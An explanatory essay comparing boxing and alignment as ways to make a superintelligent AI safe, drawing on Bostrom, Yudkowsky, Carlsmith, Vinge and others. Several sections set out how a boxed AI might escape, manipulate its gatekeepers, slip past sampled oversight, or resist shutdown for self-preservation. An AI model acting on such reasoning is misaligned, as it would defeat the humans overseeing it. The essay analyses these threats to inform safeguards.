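# Containing or aligning a superintelligent AI: does the argument from unforeseen failure apply to both?

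## What containment and alignment mean, and the question between them

A superintelligence is a system much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including planning and persuasion. People have proposed two broad ways to make such a system safe. Containment, also known as boxing, means restricting the AI's channels of influence on the outside world, so that it is safe whatever its goals are. Alignment means giving the AI goals that don't lead it to try anything its makers would reject. Many writers on AI risk think containing a superintelligence is hopeless, because it would find ways out that its keepers never imagined. They tend to think alignment is very hard but possible. They need to justify treating the two differently, since an AI could also turn out to have bad goals in ways that nobody imagined.

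Buying a house through someone else illustrates both approaches. The philosopher John Danaher, in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, uses this example to explain what economists call a principal-agent problem. The agent wants a fee and won't live in the house, and the buyer can't see how many houses the agent visited or how hard the agent bargained. A buyer who chooses containment gives the agent no power to sign and no access to the bank account, so even a dishonest agent can do little damage. These restrictions protect the buyer only if they cover every trick the agent might try. A buyer who chooses alignment sends someone who wants what the buyer wants, such as a spouse who will live there too. The spouse needs hardly any restrictions, but this approach depends on the buyer being right about what the spouse wants.

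### Bostrom's division of the control problem

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard version of this choice in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His "control problem" is how engineers can get a system to pursue the goals they intend once it is more capable than they are. Capability control limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection shapes its goals. Two guides from an online reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 13* and *Superintelligence 14*, list four methods of motivation selection and five of capability control. One of the five, anthropic capture, is a special kind of incentive, in which the AI thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to behave as the simulators would reward. The table below therefore counts it under incentives. The difficulties listed in the table come mostly from Danaher's summaries, the IEET article and *Bostrom on Superintelligence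 (6): Motivation Selection Methods* (2014).

| Kind | Method | What the makers do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Cut the system's contact with the world to a minimum | A useful system needs some contact, and it may talk its keepers round |
| Capability control | Incentives | Arrange its surroundings so that cooperation pays | It may come to distrust the people who hand out the rewards |
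| Capability control | Stunting | Hold down its speed, memory or information | Too much makes it useless, too little leaves it dangerous |
| Capability control | Tripwires | Test or monitor it, and shut it down if it crosses a line | It may evade the test, or impatient developers may undermine it |
| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Write values or rules into it | Every known moral rule has counterexamples |
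| Motivation selection | Domesticity | Give it goals that concern only a small part of the world | Its idea of a small effect has to match ours |
| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | Give it a procedure for working out what we would want | A slightly wrong procedure could be disastrous |
| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Start from a mind with good motives, such as a human one, and make it smarter | The process may magnify flaws or corrupt the motives |

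Incentives fit this list imperfectly, and Danaher thinks they overlap with motivation selection. Bostrom's most detailed example is an AI whose only final goal is to receive secret strings of numbers, which humans create in advance and lock away. The first string gives the AI 99% of the most utility it could ever have, the second gives 99% of what remains, and so on, so the next string always matters far more than all the later ones together. Bostrom reckons that the AI will always cooperate if it believes that defecting carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next string and that cooperating keeps the risk below 1%. Choosing the AI's goal looks like motivation selection, but this goal has nothing to do with human welfare, and the AI behaves well only as long as people control the supply of strings.

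*Superintelligence 20*, the guide to a later chapter, reports Bostrom's view that capability control is a short-term measure and that at some point we will want to select the motivations of AIs. The guide to the capability control chapter gives a reason to agree, which is that boxing, stunting and tripwires stall a superintelligence without giving anyone a way to use it to its full capacity, and in the meantime a less careful group can build an unrestrained one that overtakes it. On this view capability control, like slowing down AI research, gains time but solves nothing by itself. The guide adds that this may be too pessimistic, since a restrained AI might be nearly as useful as a trustworthy one, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation.

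Bostrom rejects capability control less firmly than *TheCentralArgument Map* suggests. The map, a diagram of the book's reasoning from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, shows motivation selection as the only control method with any chance of avoiding a takeover. In his own summary of the chapter, Bostrom asks which set of methods suits a given situation. Domesticity in particular combines well with a physical box, because the AI would be shut in and would also have no wish to leave.

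### What containment leaves out

Switching a system off is a different measure from containing it. The science writer Brian Clegg, reviewing Bostrom's book, complained that it gave too little thought to pulling the plug by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies the AI. Containment has to work the whole time the system is running, while a shutdown has to work only once. But a shutdown works only if somebody notices the trouble and still wants to act, and if the system has not already copied itself elsewhere. The system may also resist being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out and examines the standard argument for expecting this, which is that avoiding shutdown is a special case of self-preservation, which is useful for nearly any goal.

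Stunting, which means limiting a system's intelligence, differs from containment. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, points out in *Option control* that an agent's options depend on both its environment and its capabilities, so one can try to remove dangerous options by changing either. Containment restricts the environment without making the system less intelligent, while stunting limits the intelligence itself. Bostrom classes both as capability control, but the argument that a superintelligence would escape doesn't apply to a well-stunted system, because such a system never surpasses human intelligence.

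Another option is not to build a superintelligence at all. This is a policy for companies and governments, and it doesn't require anyone to outwit a system smarter than a human or to get its goals right. It avoids both of the doubts compared here, but it needs everyone capable of building a superintelligence to hold back.

### Modest and ambitious alignment

How hard alignment looks depends on how ambitious the goal is. Ambitious alignment means building an AI that shares human values and can be trusted to act on them in any situation. Modest alignment requires only that the AI not try to cause a catastrophe, even if it gets other things wrong.

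The computer scientist Ernest Davis defended something close to the modest goal in his review of Bostrom's book. He would pick a collection of admirable people, all dead so that the AI could not manipulate their preferences, and tell the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. Davis thought this would stop an AI from exterminating or enslaving us, though he did not offer it as a theory of ethics. He considered the search for a more ultimate morality unnecessary and dangerous, since a superintelligence might conclude that the true morality called for replacing us. One member of the reading group objected that if the instruction picks out the people described in certain books, the AI could rewrite the books. Another answered that a properly built goal would concern the people themselves and not the text. The exchange is a small example of the larger dispute,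 because a reader found the first flaw quickly and nobody knows how many more there are.

The word "misaligned" covers failures of very different sizes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines a system that places slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea. The system counts as misaligned because it has an undesirable goal, but it is no cause for worry. Thorstad argues that the error has to be much worse to cause a catastrophe. For example, the system might care far too little about people losing control of their future, or might value some other goal so strongly that achieving it outweighs that loss. Some unforeseen misalignment in the broad sense is therefore close to certain, but it does not follow that unforeseen catastrophic misalignment is likely.

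Some writers hold that "value is fragile", meaning that a very nearly right description of what we want may be almost worthless, like a phone number with one wrong digit. How far this is true is controversial, according to the reading group's guide. The fragility matters most for a system that remakes the world to fit its goals, and least for one that mostly leaves the world alone.

Containment only has to prevent disaster; it doesn't have to make the AI good. The fair comparison is therefore between containment and modest alignment. Comparing the easiest version of one approach with the hardest version of the other biases the result toward the first.

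### Goals, intelligence and the reasons to escape

Two claims about goals underlie most of the argument, and *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) is the usual source for both. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a brilliant system could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Making a system smarter therefore does not by itself make it kind. The thesis concerns what is possible, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that any particular goal is easy to install. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that separating intelligence from goals is unrealistic, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's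 needs, and so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may well be true of animals, but the problem arises even if an intelligent system has values of its own, because those values can differ from ours.

The other claim is instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave an early version, describing "drives" that will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom's list has five items: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. A system that wants only to calculate digits of pi can calculate more of them if it is still running tomorrow and has more computers. It has no grudge against its keepers, but if they stand between it and the computers,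 it has a reason to get round them. This is why people expect a contained superintelligence to want to get out even when they know nothing about its final goal. Bostrom is careful to say that only the general aims are predictable, and that the system may pursue them in ways that do not readily occur to us. (The general form of this idea, Vinge's principle, is that you cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, or you would be as smart yourself.)

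Critics think instrumental convergence supports weaker conclusions than this. Thorstad separates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI with several goals might refrain from pursuing power for similar reasons. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses decision theory to make the idea precise and finds some truth in it. But often one cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its ultimate goals, and in those cases the thesis predicts little. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. People talking about superintelligence have such agents in mind, so the limits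 Tarsney identifies are least reassuring for superintelligence.

### The question as Falkovich put it

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, published *AGI ruin: a list of lethalities*, which gives reasons to expect alignment to fail. Even there, he did not claim that any of the difficulties would be impossible for human science to solve in a hundred years. In a discussion of the essay on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, a user named Reuven Falkovich said his impression was that people put much more effort into alignment than into containment, and treated containment as impossible and alignment as "merely very difficult". He asked whether that was accurate and, if so, why. *All of Reuven Falkovich's Comments + Replies* contains his comments and some of the answers. By containment he meant mostly hardware limits on an AI's computing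 power or its influence on the world, which include some of what Bostrom calls stunting.

It was a fair description of the debate. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives the usual reasoning, which is that safety work has concentrated on alignment because people consider a superintelligence unstoppable. Carlsmith also notes in *Option control* that discussions of alignment often assume we can't realistically deny a superintelligence every option for taking over, though he thinks it is still very important to examine the tools for limiting its options.

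A user named Jay Bailey answered with the escape argument, which is that an AI smarter than you will think of ways out that you can't, so the fact that a box seems foolproof to you is no evidence that it will hold. Bailey added that you could make the AI not want to leave, but that this would mean solving a large part of alignment. Another commenter said that an AI becomes less useful the more tightly people contain it, and that they would have no reason to build a perfectly contained one.

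Falkovich replied that the same argument seemed to work against alignment, since such an alien system "may be misaligned in ways you can't think of". He suggested one possible difference, that an AI wants to escape almost by definition but has no prior stake in which goals its makers give it. But he doubted that this helped much, because only a tiny fraction of the huge space of possible goals is compatible with human life, so people generally assume that an AI will be misaligned by default.

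Bailey answered that containment makes you the AI's opponent, because it wants to get out and you have to stop it. If alignment works, the AI wants what you want, so you never have to outwit it. (Yudkowsky has turned a similar idea into a design rule, the non-adversarial principle, under which humans should never run a computation that is searching for ways to defeat them.) Bailey concluded that containment fails for an unaligned AI and is unnecessary for an aligned one. But this describes the situation once you know which kind of AI you have, and Falkovich was asking how anyone could be confident of that. Bailey agreed that it was hard to imagine what a foolproof alignment solution would look like.

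Falkovich still preferred to layer imperfect versions of both. He argued that if the layers are independent, an AI has to break through all of them. Different experts could each contribute a layer, and developers, including foreign ones, might accept extra safeguards in their hardware more readily than a demand to stop work. He wanted to say that a proof could convince him, but he could imagine being equally convinced by a proof of perfect alignment and a proof of perfect containment while a vastly smarter AI ignored both. He did not know how to change his mind from there.

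## Why a more intelligent system's plans cannot be listed in advance

Bailey's answer to Falkovich assumed that people can't foresee everything a smarter AI might try. The usual argument for this goes back to a problem in writing science fiction. Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, a page of an online encyclopedia on AI alignment, includes an account by Vernor Vinge, a novelist and mathematician who wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children, in disguise or senile. Yudkowsky later reworded this as a law that characters can't be much smarter than their authors, because to know how such a character would really think, you would have to be that smart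 yourself.

Authors can make a hero seem clever by planting a useful tool in an early chapter, setting only puzzles the hero can solve, or decreeing that a clever-sounding plan works. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a hero can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. But this only makes the hero fast, and a fast mind is easier to write than one with better thoughts. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called mere speed "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it was the important kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

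Vinge's principle extends the law from fictional characters to real agents. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in a 1997 match (*Chess and Informatics*). If you always knew where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they can't have known its moves in advance. Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) gives the same reasoning as a proof by contradiction, with a superintelligence in place of Deep Blue.

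One reader of the Arbital page objected that a person could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its program with pencil and paper. That is true, though it would take an absurdly long time. The principle is therefore about what people can foresee with their own abilities in the time they have, and it doesn't require a program's behaviour to be unpredictable even with unlimited time. The objection doesn't help the keepers of a superintelligence much, though, because a keeper who worked through its program by hand would be running a slow copy of it.

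A more important limit is that the principle only rules out predicting every move exactly. Yampolskiy accepts that people can still do better than chance, and chess shows how much better. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, yet its play mostly agreed with human theory, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), and it found no secret shortcut to winning. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, on puzzles chosen to illustrate ideas in AlphaZero's play. The grandmasters picked AlphaZero's move in 0–38% of the puzzles at first and in 42–58% after studying its lines, so they could learn some of AlphaZero's ideas but still missed about half of its moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) describe the work as preliminary and small. The puzzles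 were also at the limit of human understanding, so the scores probably understate how often a grandmaster would agree with AlphaZero in an ordinary position.

### Being sure of the result but not the moves

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this kind of ignorance with an imaginary chess player. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, as White does at the start of a game, and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5%. This forecast is well calibrated, meaning that things you rate at 5% happen 5% of the time, because exactly one of the 20 moves will occur. Now imagine RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you gave for Deep Blue. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but if you play chess at all well, you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

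The 5% means something different in each case. To simplify, suppose that every position has 20 legal moves and only one good one, and that you can't tell which it is. Deep Blue always plays the good move, so 5% is the chance that a given move is the good one. RandomBlue plays each move 5% of the time whether it is good or not. In a game of 40 moves, its chance of always playing the good one is 1 in 20⁴⁰, or about 1 in 10⁵². Your forecasts of single moves leave out your knowledge that Deep Blue plays a move because the move is strong. There is a gap between your forecast of the moves and your forecast of the result because nobody can see all the consequences of what they know. With unlimited computing power, you could work out every line of play, and your forecast of the moves would then settle your forecast of the result.

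You should also draw opposite conclusions from a surprising move by Deep Blue and the same move by RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, it must have rated that move above the one you expected, because it chooses the move its search rates highest. Since it judges positions better than you do, you should conclude that the move is stronger than it looks and that your game is going worse than you thought. If RandomBlue plays the same move, the move is probably poor, and you can expect to win sooner. By the same reasoning, a keeper who sees a superintelligence do something apparently pointless shouldn't be reassured by it.

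Believing that someone is intelligent can let you predict an outcome without predicting any particular action. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. A weak player who tries to guess the next move will make the same guess for both of them. Believing that Kasparov is better lets the weak player predict only that Kasparov will win, and a loss or a draw would count against that belief. Yudkowsky also gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict a single turn, but you can predict that you will reach the airport, as long as you are right that your friend wants you to catch the flight and knows the way.

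### Options that nobody can hold in mind

Keepers of a superintelligence usually worry more about the full range of things it could do than about its next move. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when we can't imagine all its possible strategies and can't clearly define what it can and can't do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but can be quite sure it won't knock the board over. The program is therefore easy to contain in the wider world.

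Superior intelligence is the classic cause of uncontainability, but not the only one. A program that is less capable than people overall can still surprise them if it searches among options they have trouble thinking about. Yudkowsky suggests that most stories about algorithms doing unexpected things are of this kind. Such stories show that people overlook options, not that the program was smarter than its makers.

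In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent knows facts that we don't and can use them in strategies we wouldn't recognise as good. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. This person could understand a plan to run river water over the walls. But if they saw a drawing of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to think it would work, because they don't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

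The strong form is worse for anyone guarding an AI, because it also makes inspecting the AI's plans ineffective. If an agent only thinks of more options than we do, we might still catch a dangerous plan by having the agent show us each plan before acting. But if a plan depends on facts we lack, we could read all of it and see nothing wrong. Explaining the missing facts would solve the problem, but the explanation would have to come from the agent itself or from another system that knows as much.

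### Why almost every real setting is rich

Noughts and crosses is an exception. It has nine squares, so there are at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 ways to fill them in order, and most children learn to force a draw. Vinge's principle doesn't apply because nobody can improve on perfect play, so even a superintelligence could only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy.

A domain that leaves room for surprises is called rich. The Alignment Forum page *rich domain* defines it as one with too many options, arranged too irregularly, for us to search out all the best strategies, and with rules we don't know well enough to easily prove that some event can't happen. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* instead describes a rich domain as one where more computing power keeps finding better solutions. By that test, a problem can be enormous without being rich. If one excellent solution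 is hidden among countless equally useless ones, a superintelligence may do no better than we would.

Chess shows why the two parts of the definition should be kept separate. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a universe that contains only a chessboard and two players, with the rules of chess as its laws of physics. He says this "logical" chess isn't rich. It has far too many options for anyone to search, but everyone knows all the rules. A strong program can therefore surprise us with its moves, but it can't use a rule we have never heard of. We can also be certain that it will never move a bishop like a knight. Real chess gives no such guarantee, since a player can bribe, drug or shoot the opponent, or move the pieces while the opponent is looking away.

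Noughts and crosses changes in the same way when it is played in the real world. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a program uses some of its computer's transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its human opponent in the face. The radio has a real precedent. The *rich domain* page cites an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and error, which turned transistors into a radio when it was being used to design a clock circuit. The algorithm contained no concept of a radio. It found the trick because physical parts affect one another in ways that a circuit diagram leaves out.

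Nearly every real setting is probably rich in options we haven't thought of, mainly because any game or computer sits inside the physical world, where almost everything interacts at least slightly with everything else. People are usually within reach too, and human psychology has many unknown pathways. But an option we haven't thought of may not be useful. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, yet nobody can steer the Moon by throwing pebbles. So richness gives us a reason not to trust a list of strategies, but how likely the list is to be missing something dangerous depends on the setting.

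### What physics and chaos rule out

Some limits hold even for strategies nobody has imagined. One of Yampolskiy's sources gives the example of turning lead into gold. Chemists know the rules of chemical reactions precisely and how they arise from the behaviour of molecules, so they can be confident that even an arbitrarily smart agent couldn't do it with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. This rules out a class of methods without anyone having to list them. It doesn't rule out the goal, since nuclear physicists can make tiny amounts of gold from lead. The chemical law is sound, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that lead can't become gold by any method.

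History also gives us reason to be cautious. *Advanced agent properties* asks how well people in the 10th century could have used their own understanding to set an upper limit on 20th-century technology. They would have set it far too low, and they were as human as we are. But our physics has passed far more exacting tests than anything known in the 10th century, so our limits deserve more trust than theirs did. They deserve the most trust when they rest on simple physical claims, such as conservation of energy, and much less when they rest on claims about what people can be talked into.

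Chaos limits prediction in another way. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so predictions soon fail however intelligent the predictor is. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the example of weather, where detailed simulations do worse than local historical averages after about ten days.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out such a limit for an idealised game. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the next. If the ball arrives slightly off its expected line, it hits the curved edge at a slightly different angle. The bounce doubles that difference, and the ball drifts further off course on its way to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, which is 5. In twelve bounces, an initial error the size of an atom,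 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Making the starting position a hundred times more precise, even if quantum mechanics allowed it, would add only about three bounces.

These results count strongly against stories in which a superintelligence foresees everything. In one story, an AI in a box says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, which eventually leads to factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) calls this kind of plan ridiculous, because some step would depend on something no intelligence could predict. It also suggests that people may be harder to manipulate than some writers fear. If an AI tried to test thousands of messages on an exact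 simulation of your brain, the simulation might stop matching you in under a second. But it is unclear how much of human behaviour is chaotic, and a manipulator who knows what usually works on people doesn't need an exact simulation.

Pinball also shows that an agent may lose little by being unable to predict. Heninger notes that professional players catch the ball on the flippers and send it up ramps that return it to them, avoiding the chaotic part of the board. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a reviewer quoted the claim that experts can keep a ball in play for days. One commenter pointed out that control needs less foresight when it is fast. The plasma in an experimental fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, yet fast and fairly simple control systems hold it in place by correcting small errors before they grow. The commenter also listed ways to get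 a high score without playing well, such as steering the ball with a magnet or opening the back of the machine. Heninger's proof doesn't cover these methods because it treats the rules of the game as fixed, so its limit on predicting the ball doesn't limit what someone standing next to the machine can achieve.

AI Impacts also discusses an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, where detailed prediction fails and people rely on rules of thumb. In Swedish data, doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. Barak and Edelman conclude that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts finds this unlikely, because executives may also need other qualities, such as charisma, and working out good rules of thumb takes intelligence too. It thinks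 chaos makes the gap in skill smaller than one might expect, but not close to zero.

Intelligence doesn't guarantee control over less intelligent creatures. MIRI, a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, discusses the objection that Stephen Hawking was much smarter than a cat but not especially good at predicting one, and his physical limitations left him little power to control it. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence alone confers unlimited power, but it is less reassuring as an argument for safety, because Hawking could have asked someone to put the cat in a carrier, and the cat could not have foreseen that. Arbital's *Harmless supernova fallacy* points out that a supernova releases a finite amount of energy, but a flame-retardant suit still won't protect you from it. Similarly, a limit on a superintelligence is useful only if it is low enough to prevent the harm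 we are worried about.

### Judging an agent without knowing its moves

Yampolskiy concludes from unpredictability that AI can be made safer but never completely safe. His proof doesn't support a claim that strong. It shows that we can't know every step a superintelligence will take, but unknown steps can still lead to a known result, as they do on the drive to the airport. We can't, however, assure safety by listing everything the system might do and checking that each item is harmless or blocked.

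We can still predict some things about a more intelligent system without knowing its plans. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thinks it ridiculous to say that we can't make useful predictions about a world with dominant AI and suggests starting with what the laws of physics exclude. Yampolskiy also quotes Bostrom, who expects that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. We might even recognise the work of an intelligence without knowing its purpose. Arbital suggests that if we found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that something had designed it to carry electricity efficiently, even if we had no idea what the electricity was for.

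Arbital concludes that anyone who builds an agent smarter than themselves has to approve its design without knowing exactly what it will do. Deep Blue's programmers were in this position, but they had good reason to expect it to try to win. They understood how it searched for moves and scored positions, and they had written the part of the program that defined winning.

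## The argument that a superintelligence would get out

Unlike Deep Blue's programmers, people who put an AI in a box usually can't trust its goal, so they have to rely on the box. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, thought this was hopeless. He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who held that people could confine superhuman machines and still use their results safely. Vinge asks you to imagine being locked in your home, with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. A year for you would be about 32 seconds for them. Within a few years you would surely find a way out, and your masters would have had a couple of minutes to notice.

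In another version of the passage, which a LessWrong user quotes in *satchlj's Shortform*, the prisoner comes up with "helpful advice" that incidentally sets them free. The masters follow the advice for their own benefit. If they ignored everything the prisoner said, they would have no reason to keep a prisoner.

Vinge's story and Bailey's reply to Falkovich use the same reasoning, which has four premises and a conclusion:

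1. The AI can achieve its goals better outside the box than inside.
2. A useful AI must have some channel to the outside world.
3. The channel, the hardware and the keepers together form a rich domain, so nobody can list every strategy.
4. The AI searches that domain better than its keepers do.
5. So the keepers' failure to find an exit is weak evidence that none exists.

The first premise is about motive. The other three are about capability: whether the AI has any way to act, how many ways there might be, and how good it is at finding them.

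The conclusion is about how much the keepers' evidence is worth, which depends on how good they are at finding exits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that a box has an exit its occupant could use, and that the keepers search and find none. If they could find 90% of such exits, the chance that there is one falls to about 9%. If they could find only 10%, it falls only to about 47%, and they have learned almost nothing from the search. The premises about richness and search are reasons to think that the keepers of a superintelligence are closer to the second case.

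People often draw the stronger conclusion that a superintelligence would certainly escape. That requires that an exit exists and that the AI finds it, wants to use it and gets through before anyone stops it. The premise about motive matters only here, since a box can have undiscovered exits even if the AI doesn't want to leave. Yudkowsky, quoted in Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), warns against a similar leap about alignment. He points out that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample would refute it. The same is true of the claim that no box can hold a superintelligence.

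### Whether the AI would want to leave

The usual reason to expect an AI to want to escape is instrumental convergence, since freedom would help with almost any goal. Falkovich conceded too much in granting that an AI wants to escape "almost by definition". *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sorts the conditions for a rational takeover attempt into three groups. The AI must be able to plan towards goals, its motives must have the right structure, and its incentives must favour the attempt, which means it sees at least some realistic chance of success.

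Leaving a box is a smaller step than taking over the world, but whether a system would try depends on similar conditions. A system that answers each question without caring what happens afterwards would gain nothing by getting out. One that does care about the future might still stay if it expected its keepers to catch it, or if they already gave it most of what it wanted. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in separating the claim that power is useful from the claim that agents will pursue it, a distinction Thorstad also makes. It concludes that the strength of both claims depends on which goals superintelligent agents are likely to have and how rational they are.

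The AI researcher Yann LeCun objects that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they need not care about their own survival or want to dominate anyone. This is a good answer to people who expect AIs to have animal instincts, but it doesn't answer the argument from instrumental convergence, in which an AI seeks to survive only as a means to some other goal. An AI might also pick up a concern for survival by learning from humans.

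Nobody can be sure that an AI would want to leave its box, so the premise that it would is doubtful as a prediction about AIs in general. It is still a sensible assumption for anyone designing a box, because the box has to work whatever the AI wants, and the AI's keepers would hardly need one if they knew it had no wish to leave.

### Why a useful AI needs a way to affect the world

Containing an AI is easy if nobody needs to use it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, describe one way in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers could bury the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never let anyone near them. That would make the AI safe but useless, because people want a superintelligence to do things no human can, such as inventing new technology, and for that they have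 to let some of its output reach the outside world.

Suppose the AI may talk to only one person, whom Yudkowsky and Soares call Alice. Her employers hope it will produce miraculous technology through her. Since no human could have invented this technology alone, Alice almost certainly has to do many things she doesn't fully understand. She follows the AI's instructions, and the things she makes end up in the world, so in practice the AI can act there through her.

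The argument works even if nobody can persuade Alice of anything, though people often take it to be about persuasion. She can refuse every request to connect the AI to other machines and report every attempt to win her over, and the AI will still affect the world through the ordinary work she is there to do. Yudkowsky and Soares think a smart enough AI probably could manipulate even a very suspicious gatekeeper, but a more stubborn gatekeeper wouldn't solve the problem they describe. Alice's employers would need to understand each invention well enough to know it did what the AI said and nothing else. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to inspecting a machine from an advanced alien race that has a strong incentive to trick you.

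The dilemma is strongest for open-ended invention. Yudkowsky and Soares make the broader claim that an AI allowed to affect the world enough to be useful is no longer safe. In some cases this doesn't follow, because an answer can be hard to find but easy to check. If an AI gives you the two prime factors of an enormous number, you can multiply them yourself without trusting the AI or knowing how it found them. Some designs restrict an AI's output to answers that people can check, which makes it safer but less useful. A useful AI does need some way to affect the world, but whether that is enough to make it dangerous depends on what people want from it.

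Competition pushes people towards the wider channels because a more reckless developer can overtake one that constrains its AI tightly, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. Vinge had made a similar objection to building rules into the machine's mind, which is closer to alignment than to boxing. He thought any rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. If he was right, competition counts against both boxing and alignment.

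### Whether the keepers could find the exits first

A box includes the computers and the keepers as well as the program, so it has as many overlooked options as any other real setting. Yudkowsky and Carlsmith (in *Option control*) both distinguish plans that humans couldn't think of in advance from plans that they couldn't recognise as dangerous until too late. Alice's employers would struggle even to recognise a dangerous plan, because they can read every design she receives and still not understand what it does.

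Even the plans that humans could think of may be too many to guard against. Overseers may also have too little time to inspect everything the AI does. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that needs five bad actions to copy itself out, with overseers who check one action in a thousand. The chance that they check none of the five is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%. If the AI needed a thousand bad actions, they would have about a 63% chance of checking at least one. But the AI could still succeed if it acted quickly and the overseers checked only afterwards. Carlsmith is quite pessimistic about humans blocking a full superintelligence's paths to takeover with only weak AIs to help them. He thinks they would need help from more advanced AIs, which might be dangerous or work together against them.

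Vermeer and Heitzenrater are more hopeful in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* They summarise a report for RAND, an American think tank, which proposes basing safeguards on limits that apply to any intelligence. In their example, two people want to exchange a message without an AI reading it, and they add defences as they assume the AI is more powerful. They take their keys offline, shield their equipment, switch to codes that should resist quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad, which is a truly random key as long as the message and used only once. To anyone without the key, every message of that length fits the coded text equally well, so being smarter doesn't help the AI read it.

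This is an exception to the claim that a superintelligence can always find a better strategy. But the one-time pad protects only the coded message, and the AI might still get at the key or the people who hold it. It also solves an easier problem than Alice's employers have, because the two people in the example want nothing from the AI and can ignore it, whereas keepers want to use what their AI produces.

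Vermeer and Heitzenrater do consider attacks through people. They doubt that an AI could count on persuading anyone, and point out that each attempt risks discovery. Keepers can make such attacks harder by requiring several people to approve an action, or by dividing a secret so that no one person holds all of it. The authors present this as a hypothesis to test and don't promise perfect containment. They want to make escape slow and difficult enough for people to notice and respond. This approach helps more against an AI that has to make many attempts than against one whose first attempt looks harmless.

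According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, intelligence implies the ability to achieve goals, so we should expect a superintelligence to be significantly better than humans at achieving its own. This general advantage doesn't guarantee that it would be better than its keepers at searching for a way out. The keepers design the box and can study it for years before switching the AI on, while the AI may start out knowing little about the outside world. However, the keepers have to close every exit, because the AI needs to find only one.

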